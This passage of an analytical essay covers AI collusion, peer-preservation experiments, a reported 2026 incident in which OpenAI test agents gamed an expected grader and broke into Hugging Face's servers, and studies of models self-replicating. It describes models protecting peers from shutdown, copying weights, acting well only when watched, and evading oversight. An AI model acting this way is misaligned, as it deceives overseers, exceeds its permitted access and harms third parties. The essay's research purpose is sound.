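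The size of *r* depends on what the AI wants as well as on what people offer. A million dollars might be most of what a modest system wants, but almost nothing to a system that wants the galaxy. To give the second kind 5% of what it wants, people would have to promise it a twentieth of everything. People could more easily keep such promises to an AI that got less out of each additional gain. Suppose it valued a quarter of the world's resources half as much as all of them, so that value rose with the square root of resources. A sure 5% of the resources would then be worth about 22% as much to it as having them all. A 20% chance at half of them would be worth only about 14% as much, so this AI would inform, while an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would keep quiet.

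Developers might be able to train AIs to be cautious in this way, but flawed training could leave them with a different attitude to risk. People have more direct influence over *s*. They can repair software, watch the data centres where AIs run and prepare for engineered diseases, all of which would help even if no AI ever informed on another. If *s* approached 100%, the plotters could almost certainly take everything for themselves, so people would have to offer each one more than half of everything, which they couldn't promise to two AIs at once.

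The AI also has to believe that people would reward it for informing on another system. Once it has informed, they have what they need from it, and it may have revealed goals its developer never intended. The developer would normally retrain or delete such a system. Publicly rewarding early informers would help later ones believe the promise. People would also have to reward only evidence they could check, or AIs would have a reason to accuse innocent rivals.

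In the document it uses to shape Claude's behaviour, Anthropic already promises the model that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and give AIs legal rights, as he argues in an interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025). If an AI could own property and sue over a broken contract, its reward would depend less on its developer's goodwill. It would also have a reason to preserve human courts.

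Diffusion makes such promises harder to keep. A rogue copy of an open-weight model running on rented machines may have nobody to negotiate with, and a thousand operators can't easily make a joint promise. A government could make the offer on their behalf, but the rogue copy would have to reveal its location to accept.

### How models treat another model that faces shutdown

The arguments so far are about systems that don't exist yet, but tests of existing models give some evidence about whether one AI would report another's faults. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from six developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

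Each model worked as an agent in a fictional company. In some scenarios, it graded another AI agent's work, knowing that a bad grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other agent's weights. The model learned from company files or its own stored memory how well the two had worked together before, but nobody asked it to protect the other agent.

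All eight models sometimes violated their instructions in order to protect the other agent. They inflated its grades, changed the settings that would have shut it down, copied its weights elsewhere, or behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. They did this even for agents that had been uncooperative, though more often for good partners. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

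The exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same tendency in most scenarios. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, perhaps because Google had changed the model behind its service.

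The study doesn't establish whether a model would protect another developer's system, because the experimenters varied how cooperative the other agent had been, not which company had made it. In a scenario described in *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's partner was called "Gemini Agent 2", so it was apparently from the same family. A version in which Claude and Gemini graded each other would be much more informative about rival companies' models.

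The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a bad grade. The four models tested this way protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Potter's team had suggested "AI solidarity" as one possible explanation for models protecting other AIs. The human comparison makes a general reluctance to harm colleagues a more likely explanation. A model with that reluctance might also resist a plot to harm people, but it would still be a poor choice to inspect an AI it had worked with.

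Critics can reasonably say that the scenarios are artificial and the models are imitating people. Stories about loyalty to a threatened friend are common in the text that models learn from, and a scenario about a fictional company with a doomed colleague can prompt a model to produce a similar story. Kahn cites Google DeepMind research in which earlier findings of self-preservation almost disappeared when language emphasizing the importance of the model's goal was removed from the instructions. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, says her team's instructions contained no such language. The team also tried the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies actually use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently.

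The models don't seem to have simply misunderstood the task. In the replication, the AI that classified the transcripts judged that Kimi K2.5 recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of the cases where it misbehaved. But imitation still matters for predicting how models would act in a longer conflict. A model that spares a colleague because the situation resembles a story has no agreement with that colleague, and might act differently if the story changed. Larger Qwen models also tended to protect others less than smaller ones did, though the decline was uneven.

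A developer can reduce the problem by not telling a model about its history with the system it checks, which is one of Drexler's conditions. This would be harder for operators who let agents work together for months. The best-known real example of cooperation is among OpenAI's agents during the July 2026 attack, but those agents all came from one company.

### Deals between models from different companies

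Simulated markets are a better test of bargains between different companies' models. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

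Models from three rival companies readily made deals and readily broke them. They could not inspect each other or enforce the deals, so this is weak evidence about the superintelligent systems that Dai describes. Models also differ in how readily they propose such deals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one to start price-fixing when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a 2025 experiment with models from seven companies, the share of games with strong signs of illegal price-fixing ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. OpenAI's o3 judged the games, although it was also one of the players.

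Price-fixing is different from collusion against the people an AI works for. A vending agent that fixes prices cheats customers to make money for its owner, which is roughly what the owner asked it to do. Agents that readily fix prices might still refuse to conspire against their owners.

The market experiments are more useful for testing Drexler's claim that having many varied systems makes cooperation fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly without communicating. "Patient" agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, while "short-sighted" agents considered only the present.

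| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of variety weakened cooperation, as Drexler would expect, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and cooperation largely failed only with five sellers. If the result carried over to more serious plots, a handful of leading developers might be too few for their number alone to prevent cooperation. All the language models in these comparisons came from one family, so the experiment didn't test whether cooperation is harder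 between models trained by different companies.

The information agents have also affects whether they collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of a rival's prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their plans less often, moved towards competitive prices. Sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) colluded more when they could message each other, though they often made less profit overall.

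High prices can also look like collusion when there is none. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may keep prices high because they misread the market. To test for collusion, a researcher has to make one agent undercut the others and see whether they retaliate. The same caution applies to AIs that seem to be protecting each other, since they might stop as soon as it hurt their own interests.

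A seller that breaks a price agreement doesn't necessarily report it to a regulator. People threatened by a plot among AIs would need one of them to report it, but an AI could instead betray its partners by trying to take everything for itself. Researchers could test more directly whether AIs would report each other by giving one company's model evidence of misconduct by another company's model, offering it a reward for reporting, and varying how much it could gain by staying silent.

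## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of both cases

The July 2026 attack came close to being an accidental version of that experiment. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents could see one another breaking the rules, and any of them could have tried to tell a person. It differed from the experiment in that one company had built all the agents and nobody had offered a reward for reporting.

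Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

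### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on the test with some safeguards off, and intended each to work alone and offline. But many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the code. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

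In May, during training, some agents that needed files they couldn't reach had begun leaving notes asking for them in a shared service that supplied agents with software. Other agents found the notes and added their own. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, set up a fresh copy of the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents had not yet understood what the messages meant.

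On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. About 1,200 eventually took part. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had concluded from the research paper describing the test that a grader would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected.

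This search led them to Hugging Face, which hosts datasets that might have contained records of earlier attempts at such tests. An agent first took interest in a dataset of records from GLM-5, an earlier model in the family that later helped the defenders. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, a Saturday, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. About 700 joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They also copied four private code repositories.

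Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI had put more weight on the search for answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to want mainly information about the scoring, and about 30 seemed to want mainly solutions or other agents' records. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

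About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative but never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though normally with filters against hacking.

Early on 12 July most of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and published its disclosure on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into more of its own systems, and it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that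 Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that its own agents had carried out the attack.

### What Hugging Face did with a model of its own

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data, and that system flagged the attack. When staff tried to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, the models' filters blocked them. They used GLM-5.2 instead, which produced a timeline, a list of the affected credentials and a way to tell real damage from decoys. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send any of the credentials in the log outside the company.

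GLM-5.2 was behind the frontier. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as roughly level with GPT-5.5, the generation before one of the attacking models. A defender's model can evidently be somewhat weaker than the attacker's and still be very useful for this kind of work.

But reading a log is easier than keeping an intruder out, and the agents had already got in. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some of the delay that weekend had human causes. Most of the attackers had also stopped before the company locked anyone out. The incident is therefore good evidence that an open-weight model can speed up an investigation, but much weaker evidence that one can stop an attack.

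Supporters of open weights drew broader conclusions. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have denied the company the Chinese model it used. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said the filters had "actually impaired defensive security" and wanted American models to drop such limits. Hugging Face itself more cautiously advised defenders to prepare for an emergency by vetting a model they can run themselves, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

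OpenAI would probably have identified the attack eventually even without the analysis by GLM-5.2, since its own alert led it to the stolen credentials. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, raised the possibility that it never would have. Hugging Face's investigation did make the match much easier to confirm, because it had found the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used for storage.

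### Whether verified access would have served as well

One can argue against Delangue that Hugging Face only needed a model that would do the job, and that a closed one would have been enough. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, and Anthropic runs a similar programme. PromptArmor, a security company, doubts that these programmes would have solved the problem, because they often cover only some of a provider's models.

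The investigators' experience supports the reply. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack, and its filters hindered them too until OpenAI gave them a version without them. A provider can therefore remove filters for people it knows and trusts. Hugging Face is a prominent company and would have been easy to approve, so it could probably have done much the same analysis with a closed model if it had enrolled in advance.

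Timing is a bigger difficulty for organisations that haven't enrolled. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes" of an attack. A provider can hardly vet an unknown organisation that fast, especially on a weekend night, and an attacker could pose as a victim. Small organisations that have never heard of these programmes would be the most likely to face this problem. Many of them also couldn't run a model as large as GLM-5.2, so they would need someone else to host it.

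Verified access also leaves a defender relying on a company whose model may be the attacker. If Hugging Face had used GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have been investigating the attack with one of the two models that carried it out. Wijk and colleagues had to investigate the attack with Sol, and found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. They found no sign that Sol had misled them on purpose, but couldn't rule it out.

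A model from a rival closed developer would have avoided this problem just as well as GLM-5.2 did. So for a large company with time to prepare, approved access to two or three developers' models would be nearly as good as open weights, except that the company would have to send the attack data outside its own systems. The case for open weights is stronger for defenders whom nobody has vetted.

### An attacker from a closed laboratory

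The attack counts against the assumption that a model is safe as long as its developer keeps the weights. OpenAI had security staff, monitoring and an off-switch, yet it did not learn that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems until a week after they had left. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes a statement in which Delangue concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Outsiders did notice this failure first, though only because they were its victims.

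Opponents of wide release can point to OpenAI's response. Within hours of understanding the problem, OpenAI shut down the message board and deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July it had stopped work involving the whole family of internal models and restricted access to their weights, apart from one version that it missed until the 29th. If the main attacker had been a published model, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copies, while everyone else's would have had the same training and possibly the same tendencies.

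OpenAI also repeated the test with its usual protections, the instructions and software that its customers get, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. Those results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers. Still, anyone who runs a downloaded model has to supply such protections themselves. OpenAI had to switch safeguards off to create the conditions for this attack, but a careless operator of open weights could create some of those conditions just by not adding safeguards.

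That operator probably couldn't match the scale, though. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, many of them for days, and the investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits just to analyse the records. A small group with a downloaded model of the same ability might get a few dozen agents that behaved just as badly. Wijk and colleagues think the agents did some things together that no single agent could have done alone, even if it ran for a very long time.

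### How the other agents reacted

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined in. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some had questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Most of these 533 agents had reached the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they were not typical of all the agents OpenAI had launched. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of that total. Most of the others probably never found the board, so their absence from the attack doesn't mean they refused to join it.

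The investigators had an AI model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the right authority to tell.

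A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that proposed it complied. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use.

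If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none of them would do so would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents were so alike that whatever stopped one from reporting stopped nearly all of them. Their similarity is at least part of the explanation, because about 95% were copies of one model.

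The agents also kept quiet partly because they had no obvious way to report what they saw. Developers could easily give every agent a way to contact a human and train it to do so when it sees other agents misbehave. If agents still kept quiet after that, it would be much more worrying than their silence in July.

The agents were also surprisingly loyal to the group. Some wrecked their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the others, often under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. Hardly any tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. By contrast, the rival companies' models that ran vending machines broke their deals almost at once. Training is one likely reason for the difference. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and later found that this training had also reinforced some unofficial collaboration.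 If training is the reason, the agents cooperated because they had learned the same habit, whereas Yudkowsky fears an alliance between systems with conflicting goals.

### What one company's agents can't settle

The incident provides little evidence about how rival developers' systems would treat one another, because GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model came from the same developer and probably shared much of their training. A third OpenAI model also cooperated, loosely speaking, on 19 July, when it found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to make itself an administrator, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the behaviour may be common. But nobody knows whether Claude or Kimi agents that came across this board would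 have joined the attack, ignored it or reported it. A developer could test this by putting several companies' agents on a similar board in a properly sealed environment.

No open-weight model took part in the attack, so the attack can't show whether publishing weights makes such attacks more common. It is also only one example of an open-weight model helping a defender. That model, GLM-5.2, had no contact with the agents it was investigating, so the example doesn't show whether it would have stayed on the defenders' side if the agents had been able to send it messages.

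The findings about what the agents wanted, and how many thought of telling someone, are also less certain than the headcounts, because they depend much more on Sol's reading of very long records. The investigators had nearly all the relevant transcripts, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 are probably about right. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although every fake the investigators found was a small trial. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and agreed the questions they could examine. They couldn't run the internal model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

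The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The agents were trying to score well on a test. They tried hard to deceive the automated grader but made little effort to hide from people, and most left Hugging Face when their runs ended. An AI trying to keep itself running would have had more reason to hide, and to come back after the company locked it out.

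## Whether a downloaded model could sustain and copy itself without human control

OpenAI's agents depended on the company, which owned the computers they ran on, paid the bills and could stop them once it understood what they were doing. A system that outlasted its owner's attempts to stop it would have to get computers and pay for them itself. Publishing a model's weights makes part of that job much easier but leaves the rest about as hard.

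### What a self-sustaining system needs

Such a system needs a working copy of itself, computers to run it on, money to pay for them, some way of surviving attempts to shut it down, and the ability to adapt when its methods stop working. (It can manage without money if it steals the computers.)

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write two of these needs as inequalities. A system can pay its own way if its expected revenue *R* over some period at least covers its operating costs *C*:

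E[*R*] ≥ *C*.

The costs include running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and repeating failed work. A population of copies can survive if new copies start up faster than people remove old ones:

*rate of copying* > *rate of removal*.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each day copying adds 10% and people remove 8%. The population doubles in about five weeks. If people remove 12% a day instead, it halves in about five weeks, but removing the last copy takes nearly a year. Defenders could therefore make progress for a long time before eliminating the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, gives the example of the criminal malware Emotet. Police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

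| Need | What publishing the weights changes | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy | Nobody has to steal one | Install and start a very large program correctly |
| Computing power | Nothing directly | Rent, buy or steal suitable machines |
| Income | Nothing directly | Earn or steal more than the machines cost |
| Survival | The developer can't withdraw the model | Evade hosting companies, payment companies and police |
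| Adaptation | Anyone with a copy can retrain it | Change itself without making itself worse |

A published model's weights are already on public websites, so the model can copy itself to a new machine by downloading them there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that some agents downloaded a model from Hugging Face instead of transferring it from the machine they were using, although nobody had suggested it. Even if people destroyed every running copy of a rogue open-weight model, anyone could start another from the published weights.

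### What one copy would have to earn

The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is

*parameters* × *bits per parameter* ÷ 8.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The accelerators (specialised AI chips) in many data centres have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone need 18 of them, and running the model takes more memory. In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the rent for two such accelerators, Nvidia H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour. They ran a much smaller open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, on a single A100, an older accelerator that rented for $1 to $2 an hour.

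| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 27 billion |
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 13.5 gigabytes |
| 80-gigabyte accelerators | 18 | 1 |
| Rent per hour | $45 to $72 | $1 to $2 |
| Rent per week | about $7,600 to $12,100 | about $170 to $340 |
| Rent per year | about $390,000 to $630,000 | about $8,800 to $17,500 |

These figures are a minimum for the large model. Companies often rent H100s in groups of eight, so running a copy of Kimi K3 would probably take 24 of them and cost $60 to $96 an hour.

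A large model is expensive to start, but not necessarily expensive per agent, because one loaded copy of the weights can serve many agents at once. If thirty agents shared the 18 accelerators, each would have to earn only $1.50 to $2.40 an hour, about as much as a small model would need to earn on its own machine. The agents would need extra working memory, and they would be easy to stop, since shutting down those few servers would stop all thirty.

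There is little evidence about what agents can earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. That would just cover the cheapest rent for the small model and about 2% of the rent for Kimi K3. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. That 2025 score is a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026, because the length of task that agents can finish has been doubling roughly every four months, according to a METR estimate that Air and colleagues quote.

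The company iLands has provided a more recent but less formal test. It runs agents that have to earn enough to pay for their own operation, and more than a dozen of them wrote to the website Futurism within six weeks asking for paid work or money. One agent, called Yun, reported "zero orders in 26 days" and was still trying to earn its first $20, as Tangermann (2026) recounts in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*. Yun may have been bad at selling, and its account of hardship may have been part of the pitch. But Tangermann also gives a reason that would apply to better agents, which is that nobody needs to pay a stranger's agent for an article that ChatGPT will write for free.

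Diffusion works against a rogue system partly by lowering what it can earn. If thousands of companies can rent out the same open-weight model, they will push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. A rogue copy has the same costs, plus the cost of hiding, and can't sign a contract or sue a customer who doesn't pay. An agent that earned $2 an hour and spent $1.50 would need three weeks to save enough to run a second copy for one week.

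Fraud and theft don't have to compete on price in the same way. METR (2024) at first expected rogue agents to struggle to earn enough to buy more hardware, but concluded that even fairly weak agents could find revenue in many areas. It saw no decisive barrier that would stop them from growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. This was a judgement about possible routes, since no agent had followed one that far.

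Spending money seems easier for software than earning it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that pay for new commercial servers in Bitcoin and copy themselves onto them. Software can evidently buy itself a place to run, as long as someone or something keeps supplying the money.

### How models have scored

RepliBench, a set of tests AISI published in 2025, divides replication into 20 groups of tasks, including buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet that standard, but a system would need to be much more reliable to survive for months.

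AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 tests over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. A system with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

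Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process and said the results crossed a red line. They first reported that an agent built on an open-weight model from Meta had started a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one built on an open-weight model from Alibaba had done so in 90%. In a later study, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, including some built on models with only 14 billion parameters.

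Critics gave the experiments little weight because computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without threatening humanity. A virus usually fails once people repair the flaw it relies on, and it doesn't become more capable by spreading. Air and colleagues also point out that the Fudan agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. The agents had no rent to pay, and nobody was trying to stop them. The experiments showed that a modest model could carry out an installation, which is one of the five needs.

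Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade made the agents break into the second machine before copying themselves to it. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs (33%) in which it did not refuse. A larger, 122-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 19%, although it refused the task more than half the time. In one demonstration, the smaller model copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and no person intervened after the first instruction.

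They also tested closed models, which had no access to their own weights and had to install the larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Published weights could therefore help even a closed model that escaped human control, since it could set up an open-weight model to continue its work. But the replacement would be a different and probably weaker model, and might not pursue the same goals for long.

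The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had a single planted weakness, no other defences and easily accessible login details, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. To replace itself before being removed, a copy would have to try about three such machines at a 33% success rate, or about seventeen at 6%, the larger Qwen model's rate on the third machine in a chain. It might well have time, because one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. But few servers on the internet have suitable accelerators, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle.

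In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a way around the shortage of accelerators. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without human help. Theirs used an open-weight model small enough to run on one accelerator, and infected machines that couldn't run the model sent their requests to machines that could. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

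This answers part of the criticism of the Fudan work. The worm didn't depend on a single flaw, and it exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. Its computers also cost nothing. But Guan and colleagues had given every machine on the network a common weakness, and a week on a test network is weak evidence of how long the worm would last once security companies were looking for it.

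In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, the cheapest hardware anyone has tried. Saxton (2026), who describes the study in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports a speed of 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. An agent that has to read error messages and try again could use that many on a single problem.

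Zhou and Freeman found that models small enough to run on such devices, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the separate steps of spreading to them but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in order. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, completed the sequence and reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman regard this result as an upper limit because they had left the devices open to anyone who connected. GLM-5.2 is also far too large to run on a few TV boxes.

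Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Saxton's experiment suggests that the smallest models are still far from that level. He let a one-billion-parameter model control three devices in his house, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list and didn't exist.

### Whether any system has done this by itself

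There is no well-documented case of an AI system sustaining and copying itself without human control. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman, who said in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The iLands agents beg for money, but a company runs them and can turn them off. In July, OpenAI's agents had stolen credentials and administrator access to other people's servers, which might have helped them begin to sustain and copy themselves, but they used them to find out how a test was scored.

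A model that could copy itself would not necessarily try to. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks. But METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests up to 2025.

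Researchers can set up situations in which models try to copy themselves. In one 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without those documents, it did so in 0.5% of trials. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when put under pressure while managing a group of servers. A model may therefore copy itself to achieve some other goal, even if survival is not a lasting goal.

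The lack of motive is less reassuring for a model with published weights than for a closed one, because a person can tell the model to spread. Several of the Qwen models refused some of Air and colleagues' requests, but they often complied when the request was reworded, and fine-tuning could remove the refusals altogether.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

An agent can also multiply without copying a model. OpenClaw, a popular free program for running AI agents, stores what makes each agent distinctive (its instructions, its personality and some of its memory) in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Kimi K3's weights are about 28 million times larger. The agent does its thinking with whatever model it pays to use over the internet. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such an agent could reproduce by copying its text files to another server and starting OpenClaw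 there.

An agent that sends requests to a model instead of copying the model's weights doesn't need accelerators, and current models can already copy such an agent. The agent still has to pay for an ordinary server and for every request. The essay predicts that this problem will arrive sooner than models that copy their own weights and will be much less dangerous. It expects the likely harm to resemble that of computer viruses, mainly scams, spam and wasted computing power.

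People could stop this kind of agent in several ways. The company that hosts its server could close the account, a payment company could freeze its money, and someone might find a flaw in the agent program. The model's provider has the most power, since the agent can do nothing without the model. But somebody has to notice the agent first, and its server looks like those of thousands of legitimate businesses that also send requests to a language model.

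OpenAI has already stopped one set of AI personas from spreading among users. Users of its GPT-4o model shared prompts that brought out supposedly "awakened" personas, and some people became deeply attached to them. *Persona self replication experiment* reports that OpenAI trained its models not to support such personas, then redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed 4o from its chat service despite protests. The prompts are still available, but pasting them into another company's model doesn't reliably bring back the same persona. The personas needed people to spread them, so they were easier to stop than an agent that could rent its own server would be.

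OpenAI could shut down GPT-4o because it controlled the weights and the machines. If 4o had been an open-weight model, devoted users could have kept it running. An agent that relied on an open-weight model could likewise switch hosting companies if one refused to serve it, and no single company could stop the others from serving it. If every company refused, the agent would have to run the model itself and pay to rent the accelerators.

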